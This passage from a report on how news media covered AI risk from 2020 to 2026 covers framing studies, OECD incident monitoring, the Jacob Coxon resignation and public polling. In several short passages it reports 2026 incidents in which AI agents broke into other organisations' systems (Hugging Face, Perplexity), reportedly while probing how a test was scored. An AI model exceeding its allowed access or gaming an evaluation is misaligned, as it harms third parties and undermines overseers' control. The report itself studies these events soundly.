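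The sample also limits conclusions about whole regions. Its Chinese outlets are China Daily and the South China Morning Post, which publish in English and are not typical of what people in China read. The clearest result is that these four North American newspapers portrayed AI more negatively than the other eight outlets did, though about two-thirds of those four papers' AI articles were neutral or positive.

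### Why counts and shares differ

When coverage of a subject grows quickly, the number of worrying articles can rise sharply even if their share changes little. Ryazanov and colleagues found an average of 132 articles a month before ChatGPT's release and 842 after it. (They report a tenfold increase in attention in their abstract, but these figures amount to just over sixfold.) The share of articles containing danger language rose about seven points, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, while the number of such articles rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377.

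The starting year also affects whether a study finds that coverage grew or shrank. In the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, coverage of AI peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. Coverage in 2022 was lower than in 2019 but much higher than in 2012.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses an automated monitor to track reports of harm from AI. A news database groups articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An incident involves actual harm from AI, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm.

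According to a press summary of the OECD's figures, the number of reported incidents rose from 92 to 324 a month while their share of AI news fell. This is possible only if total AI news grew even faster than the incidents, which increased 3.5 times. The OECD's software examines about 1,000 AI events a day, or 30,000 a month, and 324 is 1.1 percent of that. For the earlier share to have been higher, there must have been fewer than about 8,500 AI events a month when the count was 92.

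This calculation is approximate because the OECD does not date its figure of 1,000 events. It also gives two averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and 30 a day, and only the lower one fits 324 a month. The direction of the trend is slightly uncertain too. The OECD says on the website of its monitor, *AIM*, that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the team behind the monitor described the relative rate as stable in a talk in January 2026.

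The share of AI news about harm can fall because reporters write many more articles about AI companies' profits, so a fall doesn't mean that AI has become safer. A rising count of reports doesn't prove that AI does more harm either, since reporters may have become more alert to it. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall even while reporters describe more cases of it.

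The monitor covers a broad range of events. Its entries for 12 November 2026 include two hazards: a new Israeli missile that uses AI to navigate, and a speech in which a governor of the US Federal Reserve warned about jobs. Two other entries cover overlapping allegations that candidates in South Korea cheated in exams with AI glasses. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event. An attack in May that researchers traced in September to an AI company could therefore count twice.

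The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, relies more on its editors' research. Its summer 2026 roundup included a cluster of cases from Kosovo, where an editor had looked closely at the local press after reports of faked media around an election. The AI Incident Database (2026) warned against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Reporters who use these figures can easily miss such warnings. In January 2026, TIME reported that cases of malicious people using AI had grown eightfold since 2022. But the AI Incident Database has explained that it took in fewer reports in 2022 because its data collection was limited, and that the actual number of incidents had not fallen. Malicious use may well have grown a lot, but counting from an artificially low year exaggerates the increase.

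### How hype and alarm can grow together

In nearly half of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, the writer focused mainly on either the benefits or the costs of AI but also mentioned the other side. A researcher looking for either promises or problems will find them in these articles.

Researchers also disagree about what hype is. Vicsek and colleagues define it as extremely positive expectations together with rising media attention, and AI did not meet that definition in 2021 and 2022. Other scholars also count exaggerated fears as hype. Suppose a chief executive predicts that his company's AI will soon replace most office workers. The broader definition counts this as hype, but a coder who records benefits and drawbacks might record it as a drawback, and software that labels situations might label it a warning. If the press prints more such predictions, one study will report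 that hype is increasing, while another will report that alarm is increasing.

Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. Most of the early studies that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed found broadly positive coverage, but those studies ended before ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues found a darker tone in their own data, which ends in May 2023. These results don't contradict each other, but neither describes current coverage.

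None of these content analyses includes articles published after October 2024, so they all miss the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Simon's count stops in June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. The OECD's monitor extends to the autumn, but it counts events and does not record whether a newspaper presented a break-in as a setback for one company or a danger to humanity.

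A study of that autumn would have to separate changes in the press from changes in the world, since more alarming coverage would not be evidence of panic if reporters were accurately describing more alarming events. Researchers could select the same newspapers in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026 and have people code whether each frightening claim is supported by a documented incident, a test result or a forecast. If the growth came mainly from documented incidents, events would be the more likely explanation. The researchers would need to look further if it came mainly from forecasts, to find out who made them and whether reporters had asked for evidence.

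## How coverage of AI risk changed from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 a typical news story on the dangers of AI was about a biased algorithm or a face-recognition system. By September 2026 television presenters were asking a former Anthropic researcher whether AI would kill everyone. Reporters usually took up a new subject after an event gave them a new kind of story, and they kept covering the older subjects.

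The table gives prominent frames up to 2025, with a headline for each, but does not rank them by number of articles. Allaham and colleagues counted articles and found that extinction was a minor subject even after it reached the front pages in 2023.

| Period | Frame | Headline | Outlet | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Bias and surveillance | "Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm" | New York Times | Academics, reporters |
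| 2023 | Extinction | "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn" | BBC | Campaigners, academics, company leaders |
| 2024 | Company governance | "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance" | New York Times | Insiders |
| 2025 | Jobs | "Behind the Curtain: A white-collar bloodbath" | Axios | A company leader |
| 2025 | Chatbot harms | "A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In." | New York Times | Families, their lawyers, reporters |
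| 2025 | Data centres | "Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door" | New York Times | Residents, reporters |
| 2025 | Superintelligence | "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead" | New York Times | Former insiders, campaigners |

### Bias and surveillance, 2020 to 2022

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Its error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Two years later Kashmir Hill of The New York Times showed readers how errors in face-analysis software could harm a person. She reported that police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, for shoplifting after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a man in security footage.

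Hill had also exposed Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photographs from websites and let police search them by face. Companies and officials could quickly adopt remedies for the problems described in stories like these. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition software for a year.

Gebru made news that December when she left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper, which she wrote with colleagues, covered biased training data, energy use and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Reporters also began asking whether a company would let its researchers criticise its products, a question that came up again on a larger scale in 2024.

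In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that he believed the company's chatbot was sentient. Specialists overwhelmingly rejected the claim, and Google fired him. That year the public also got its first good image generators. Brett Neely, who was then editing NPR's coverage of conspiracy theories, told Rose that OpenAI's early image models had changed how he saw the subject because anyone could now invent a picture and spread it.

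### The two letters of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, reporters could test an advanced AI system themselves. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a long conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The unease in his story came from his own experience with the chatbot.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time newspapers reported it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter warned of propaganda, job losses and losing control of civilisation, so reporters could choose which danger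 to stress.

Many headlines about the letter put a celebrity first. The Times' was "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I., Citing 'Profound Risks to Society'". Musk's signature helped the letter get noticed, though no leading laboratory paused. He had also incorporated a competing company, xAI, that same month, but reporters discovered this only in April. Gebru and her co-authors on the language-model paper objected that the letter focused on an imagined future while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power.

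Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, was harder to suspect of a commercial motive. He left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The Times called him "The Godfather of A.I.", as did many other outlets.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy, published a 22-word sentence. It called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The text was short enough that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It did not estimate how likely extinction was, explain how it might happen or propose a specific remedy.

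The names were therefore the main news. Academics had written about extinction for years, but now the people building the technology were warning about it, and reporters could attribute the word to them. Readers learned that prominent people took the danger seriously, but little about why.

### Insiders and company governance, 2024

Coverage shifted in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days. For the next year, many of the biggest stories were about who controlled AI companies and whether their leaders kept their word.

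Insiders supplied most of this material, including the exit agreements that Vox published in May 2024 and the open letter from employees a few weeks later. Reporters could check the signature on an agreement, which made these stories stronger than a warning about the future. But the two kinds of claim often appeared together. When Roose reported the employees' letter in The Times, he included Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Kokotajlo had seen how OpenAI treated departing staff, but his estimate was a judgement about the future.

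The governance frame also gave lawmakers a manageable task. They could write protection for whistleblowers without first deciding whether extinction was likely.

### Jobs, chatbots, data centres and superintelligence, 2025

No single subject dominated coverage of AI risk in 2025. In May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Much of the alarm in the story came from Amodei himself, though Axios chose the word "bloodbath".

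In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and introduced parental controls within weeks of the lawsuit. Court papers and chat records gave reporters specific evidence of what the chatbot had written, but could not establish how far it had caused his death.

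Data-centre stories often began with residents who objected to higher electricity bills, water use or noise. Such stories can easily suggest more than the reporter has established. The Times, for example, described a couple in Georgia whose water supply failed after Meta started building a data centre nearby. Meta said a groundwater study had found that the data centre was unlikely to be the cause. The words "When Meta Built Next Door" in the headline about the couple's dry taps are accurate about the timing, but most readers will take them to mean that Meta caused the failure.

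Extinction risk also returned to the news, now framed as the danger of superintelligence. Former insiders published *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence. The signers included Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, a pairing odd enough to be newsworthy. The administration's answer came in October 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that favoured it. A year later, critics made much the same accusation about Jacob Coxon.

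### What the summer incidents added

Before 2026, reporters writing about extinction relied on forecasts, thought experiments and laboratory tests. After the Hugging Face attack in July, they could describe something agents had done to another company. The German wiki story followed on 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned.

News outlets immediately connected these events. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) described both the wiki and the Hugging Face attack alongside Coxon's warning. The Hungarian site Infostart did the same in *„Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői”* (2026). It also explained that agents might take steps their developers neither expected nor noticed, which is a fair summary of what the incidents established.

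These incidents did not establish that AI could or would kill humanity. According to METR, the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how a test was scored. To conclude that AI will cause extinction, a reader must also accept that much more capable systems are coming, that companies will be no better at controlling them, and that such systems would have both the means and a reason to harm people on a vast scale. There may be good arguments for each of these claims, but they would have to rest on evidence beyond a description of a break-in.

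Coxon made this distinction on CNN when he told Anderson Cooper that the worst current models could do was probably to hack into something and damage infrastructure. He blurred it on Fox News when he told Bret Baier that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control them". The incidents are good evidence of failures of control, but the claim that the same failures would continue in better-designed systems is still a forecast.

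### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* (2026), moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him.

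He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

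Coxon told the Journal that the world was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quoted him telling WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic talked of an "endgame" and of "crunch time" for humanity. He suggested costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

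Coxon feared that pressure to race would make a company cut corners, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon had not called either company's safety work fake. Coxon thought the work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

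Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and others called Coxon a "whistleblower" in headlines, but he rejected the label because he had not revealed company secrets. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he saw himself as repeating in public what researchers discussed among themselves. He had neither the documents nor the evidence of a broken rule that someone who had followed the OpenAI exit papers might have expected, so reporters had to judge his account by other means.

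### Why this warning spread

A day later, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who read the thread may be much lower. Television spread the story much further, with Coxon speaking to CNN, Fox News, CBS and MS NOW. He also spoke to NPR for *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026).

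Similar warnings had attracted less notice. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and later wrote that "we may not survive this". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had urged extreme caution in a blog post. According to Infostart's summary, he wrote that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that nobody was prepared for how fast the systems were improving. But he also saw a reason to keep developing AI, because people might need advanced systems to defend themselves against other AI.

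Pachocki's argument is hard to fit in a headline, whereas Coxon offered a short, frightening sentence and a personal sacrifice, a few days after the wiki story. He also came from the part of the company that makes models more capable, so nobody could dismiss him as a safety specialist defending his own field. The Hindustan Times profile said worrying developments had been piling up without separately capturing the world's attention, and that Coxon set off a reaction to all of them. That explanation is reasonable, but reporters and television producers also chose to keep covering the story.

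Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) described a "tidal wave of media coverage". Its columnist admitted that journalists covering AI had little idea how serious the threat was, since specialists disagreed. He also thought the volume of coverage had itself created a sense of impending crisis.

NPR called Jacob Coxon a "former Anthropic researcher", while The Information called him a "doomsayer" in its headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) quoted his remark that AI development did not look very different from "Terminator". Coxon made that comparison himself, though reporters often get the blame for science-fiction comparisons. He also accepted the word "doomer", provided it meant someone who thinks people will die unless they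 change course.

### Support from colleagues, and the replies of two chief executives

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

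Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their human overseers, also backed Coxon. TechCentral.ie quoted him as saying that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be more worried. LBC included his note that he was writing in a personal capacity.

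Their support made Coxon's report about his colleagues' beliefs much more credible because they still worked at Anthropic and spoke under their own names. But two people who chose to speak can't establish what most developers think. Anthropic's official response was that it built models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to TechCentral.ie.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, he called for a slower pace and promised to let in outside evaluators, and Altman soon supported him. The Hindustan Times profile fairly summarised their statements as rival leaders agreeing that it was time to slow down, but at that point they had firmly committed only to giving outsiders access. President Trump said the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns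 as "fearmongering".

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with Coxon. The first account of his views came from an investor who heard him at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*, the investor said Huang had called Coxon's comments "deeply untrue", arrogant and dismissive of the industry's safety work.

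Huang then spoke for himself in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He said there was "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and that scaring people was irresponsible. He thought existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry were enough. CBS told readers that Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion because of demand for AI chips, and asked Huang why Americans should trust him. He answered that Nvidia's success depended on safe products. The question gave readers a reason to consider his incentives that the quotation alone would not have given them.

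Other outlets continued to cover the exchange for several days. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, led with Huang's suspicion of the AI leaders who wanted a slowdown. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reported that Huang found predictions of doom "hurtful". Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, compared Huang's new position with his statement a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

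### Personal estimates and evidence

The speakers were often answering different questions, as this comparison shows.

| Speaker | Claim | Period | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon on X | AI could kill everyone | By the end of the decade | A report of what developers believe |
| Coxon to the Journal | Things could be out of control | By the end of 2027 | His own forecast |
| Hubinger | More than a 10 percent chance of human extinction | Within the next decade | A personal estimate |
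| Marks | AI could cause extinction or something similar | In the next few years | A report of what developers believe |
| Huang | No chance of the end of the world | 2030 | A personal estimate |

Huang and Hubinger do not directly contradict each other, because the decade Hubinger refers to runs to 2036. Huang's forecast also does not show that Coxon misreported his colleagues' views, since developers may sincerely fear something that turns out to be impossible.

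Hubinger's number is also one well-informed person's judgement rather than a measured risk, and another specialist with the same information may arrive at a very different number. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but nobody can test an estimate of human extinction that way. Huang complained that such predictions were "not grounded in science", but his own estimate of zero has the same weakness and implies much more certainty.

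Infostart correctly described Hubinger's figure as a personal estimate, and Stanciuc warned readers to be precise about what such a probability means. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) was less clear. It wrote that "some experts privately fear" a double-digit risk inside the laboratories, which made such estimates sound secret, although Hubinger had published his under his own name.

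The distinction between current and future models was just as important. Coxon and Hubinger both said that existing models did not threaten humanity with extinction, and International Business Times reported both qualifications. Mint also reported that Coxon meant future systems. An opinion piece in TechCentral.ie quoted Hubinger's 10 percent without the qualification and soon moved on to AIs "going rogue" over the summer, so a reader could easily conclude that models already in use might kill everyone.

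Other mistakes concerned who was speaking or what they had said. NDTV attributed Hubinger's words "AI could kill all humans" to Coxon. *WSJ*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, wrongly called Coxon a leading developer at Anthropic, and Asianet Newsable's headline called him an "exec". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* misreported him as saying that Anthropic wanted to be first to build an "uncontrollable" system. He had said that it was racing to build superintelligence despite the danger.

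Several of these errors appeared in articles that summarised another outlet's interview. Reporters who spoke to Coxon could ask what he meant, while writers working from a viral quotation had less information and just as little time. These examples are too few to estimate how much of the coverage was wrong, but they show that a cautious statement can lose its qualifiers in one or two retellings, even when the original interview was sound.

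### Claims about Coxon himself

Critics soon investigated Coxon's past. The conservative site Townhall collected three of their accusations: that he had barely worked at Anthropic, that he had taken money from a donor worried about AI, and that campaigners had organised his departure.

Townhall wrote that Coxon had spent "less than two months" at Anthropic. It relied on a social-media post by Jordan Schachtel, who had corrected this claim once and then repeated it, citing a photograph of Coxon at a machine-learning conference in July. Coxon told Axios he had worked at Anthropic for four months, two months short of the six he needed before any of his shares vested. Mint and NDTV took his figure from the same interview, so they did not confirm it independently. Four months is the better-supported number because Coxon gave it openly to a reporter and Anthropic could easily have contradicted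 it.

Coxon had about three years' experience across the two companies, but even four months is a short time to learn what Anthropic's senior staff think. Readers therefore had reason to be more cautious about his description of that company's culture than about some of his other claims. Hubinger and Marks partly made up for this, since both knew Anthropic independently of Coxon.

His shares received attention because critics suspected a publicity stunt to raise Anthropic's value. He left before they vested, which is good evidence against that kind of personal financial motive. According to NDTV, he kept stock in OpenAI, so he could lose money if his accusations hurt the company. Readers still needed to know that he had a stake in one of the companies he was criticising.

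The second accusation was about a scholarship. Townhall reported that in 2022 Coxon received $20,000 from a programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The report remains unconfirmed. If true, the scholarship is relevant to a profile of him, because the couple's money also funds many groups that warn about AI, but it would not be much evidence that anybody bought his opinion four years later. After 2022 he spent most of his time making AI more capable, and a friend tried and failed to persuade him that pretraining was dangerous work. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which Coxon accused of gambling with people's lives.

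Coxon did have older connections to people who worry about AI. At school he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in London he lived among the rationalists, a community that prizes careful reasoning and has long discussed AI risk. But a former OpenAI colleague, Will DePue, told the profile's reporters he was a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. These details explain how he came to take extinction seriously, but they don't show when he decided to resign or who, if anyone, encouraged him.

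The accusation of coordination is better supported. Townhall noted that three prominent advocates, Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. A programme officer at Coefficient Giving was the fourteenth person to repost it. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, called the thread the start of a sophisticated and well-funded public-relations operation.

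Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward. "Not at all," Coxon replied. In a Hindustan Times profile published about a week later, however, he said that the decision to leave was his alone but that he had afterwards consulted friends and people who work on AI safety. These people soon helped spread his statements.

The two accounts are consistent only if Coxon did not count seeking advice as working with anyone. He may not have, in a fast television interview, but his reply to Baier left viewers with an incomplete picture. He could easily have said that he had asked for advice after making up his mind. Outlets that reported only his denial left out relevant information, as did those that treated quick reposts as proof of a plot.

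An interview with the Journal on the day of the announcement would normally need some preparation, and campaigners may well have known that the thread was coming. But that doesn't show that they wrote it, paid for it or persuaded him to resign. A reporter would need messages, drafts or payment records from before his decision to establish that. Coordination also wouldn't make his claims false. Reporters would still have to check them, as they do when companies plan announcements with public-relations staff.

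### From October to December

Neely said in October that Coxon's resignation had sped up NPR's work on AI without necessarily changing its approach. He wanted his reporters to discuss specific harms already happening, not only whether someone was building "Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. He was also interested in the contradiction of company leaders calling their technology frightening and asking for regulation while they kept releasing new versions. When Rose asked whether his team ever felt like the "doomer desk", Neely said the disruption was visible while many of the benefits were still theoretical.

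The stories that followed contained more that reporters could check. Anthropic opened its offices to METR in October. In November California sued OpenAI, and the Australian government released its correspondence about the Medicare breach. Huang was in the news again, this time for his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore data-centre company. Like the strongest stories of 2024, these concerned agreements, court filings and emails, and reporters could cover them without deciding whether humanity would survive the decade.

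News outlets also kept covering resignations, even old ones. In November, NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* reported on an essay by Ivan Vendrov, who had left Anthropic in April 2023. Vendrov described brilliant colleagues and leaders open to criticism, but doubted whether the company's approach to safety would work for more powerful systems. He had reconstructed much of the essay from memory and told readers not to treat his experience as a description of Anthropic as a whole. NDTV included that warning in the article, but the headline gave no date, so anyone who saw only the headline could have thought the three-year-old departure was new.

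AI risk was still in the news in December, when reporters covered an autonomous agent's attempt to break into Perplexity's cloud account. Without a content analysis of these months, it is uncertain whether there were as many stories after September as before. The examples suggest that attention continued but shifted from Coxon's forecast to lawsuits, break-ins and the terms on which outsiders may inspect a company.

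## What the public thinks, and what coverage does to it

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it, but almost none mention it when asked to name the country's biggest problem. Fewer than half of voters call it very important to their vote. People often mix up these three measures, so a headline such as "Americans fear AI" may be true of one and misleading about another. News coverage could affect any of them, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the events it reports.

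### Concern when pollsters ask

Questions that pollsters repeat word for word give the best evidence of change in public opinion, because small differences in wording can shift the answers. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026), which covers a Quinnipiac poll, and Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), which covers a Gallup poll.

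| Pollster | What Americans said | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew | AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% (2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
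| Gallup | Workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Pew surveyed 3,488 adults and Quinnipiac 1,397, so increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the five questions are about work, and none is about extinction. In Pew's June survey, another 37 percent said they were equally concerned and excited, and only 9 percent were mainly excited.

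Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Britain was in between, and the median across all 25 countries was 34 percent.

Several American polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

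In an Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many wanted the government to protect workers.

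Another October poll, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, asked about individual dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 percent
- The loss of many jobs: 65 percent
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 percent
- Greater economic inequality: 54 percent
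- Human extinction: 33 percent

One in three is a lot of people for a danger that reporters rarely covered before 2023. But "high risk" doesn't mean any particular probability. Someone who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade could reasonably call that a high risk, while someone else might use the phrase only for something more likely than not.

None of these autumn polls can show how far Coxon's warning or the summer's break-ins changed opinion, because the pollsters had not asked the same questions before. Comparing different polls can even suggest that opinion moved in the opposite direction from the way it did. In March, 55 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In October, 49 percent told Ipsos that AI was bad for them personally. Concern may not have fallen between the two polls, since Quinnipiac asked what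 AI will do and Ipsos asked what it is like now. Quinnipiac also phoned people, while Ipsos used a standing panel. In the same Ipsos poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, so people's answers depend on whether they are thinking of themselves or of everyone.

### Naming AI without a prompt

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words (Gallup, 2026), and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. From April to September 2026, the category for the advancement of computers and technology never rose above 1 percent, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

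That figure probably understates worry about AI. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and a driver who expects a self-driving lorry to replace him may answer "jobs". People were also choosing among urgent problems, including high prices and a war with Iran. Gallup dates the latest of these polls to 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned, so it can't show whether coverage of his warning made more people name AI.

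Many stories mention AI only in passing, and a story about a company's new product gives readers little reason to see AI as a national problem. This may help explain why fewer people name AI than one might expect from McCombs and Shaw's study of 1968, which found that the news closely matched voters' concerns.

AI is not prominent in the only comparable worldwide results either. In Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, the main concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

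### Voting and other action

Before the congressional elections of November 2026, 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 percent. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54 percent said AI was very important, compared with 34 percent among supporters of Republicans.

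Voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. When Pew let them name issues in their own words, government ethics came second after the economy with only 9 percent, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. AI must have scored no higher than that.

What people want from Congress follows a similar pattern. In the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living. Many people who think the government should keep AI under control apparently want it to do other things first.

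Data centres are a more immediate political problem for candidates. Pew found that 61 percent of voters disliked it when leaders supported building them nearby, including 43 percent who disliked it a lot, while only 8 percent liked it. Republicans also disliked it by about three to one, although 42 percent had no view either way. People who opposed a local data centre told Quinnipiac they were mainly worried about electricity costs, water and noise, so a politician could lose support over AI even among voters who don't fear what the models might do.

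Even these answers describe intentions. To measure action, researchers would have to record what people do, such as signing a petition, giving money or calling a representative's office.

### How people describe AI

Some people in the October AP-NORC poll also spoke to reporters. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, pictured a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway he uses. He also brought up the film "Terminator", and said he could do nothing to control where AI ended up. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, feared that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but its speed didn't bother her. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, uses AI to prepare assignments and worries about what it does to children.

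Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied such explanations more systematically, though their interviewees worked in AI. In 2021 and 2023, they held 57 interviews with 44 professionals they had found through LinkedIn. They also analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter users up to April 2023. Their software grouped words used in similar contexts, and the researchers labelled each group, for example as "Job Replacement".

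The interviewees disagreed about three things. The first was whether people design AI from rules or let its abilities emerge from huge amounts of data. Diana, a manager, complained that her field had lost interest in cause and effect and that people "just want to predict, predict, predict". The second was whether AI has something like a mind. Sergio said it was "still a tool", while Raymond called one system "an early proto-entity". The third was morality, especially whether to slow AI down. Deepak compared AI companies to the British Empire, which bought cheap Indian cotton and sold it back as cloth. Richard said he had his own ethics "covered" and so saw no need to discuss the subject further.

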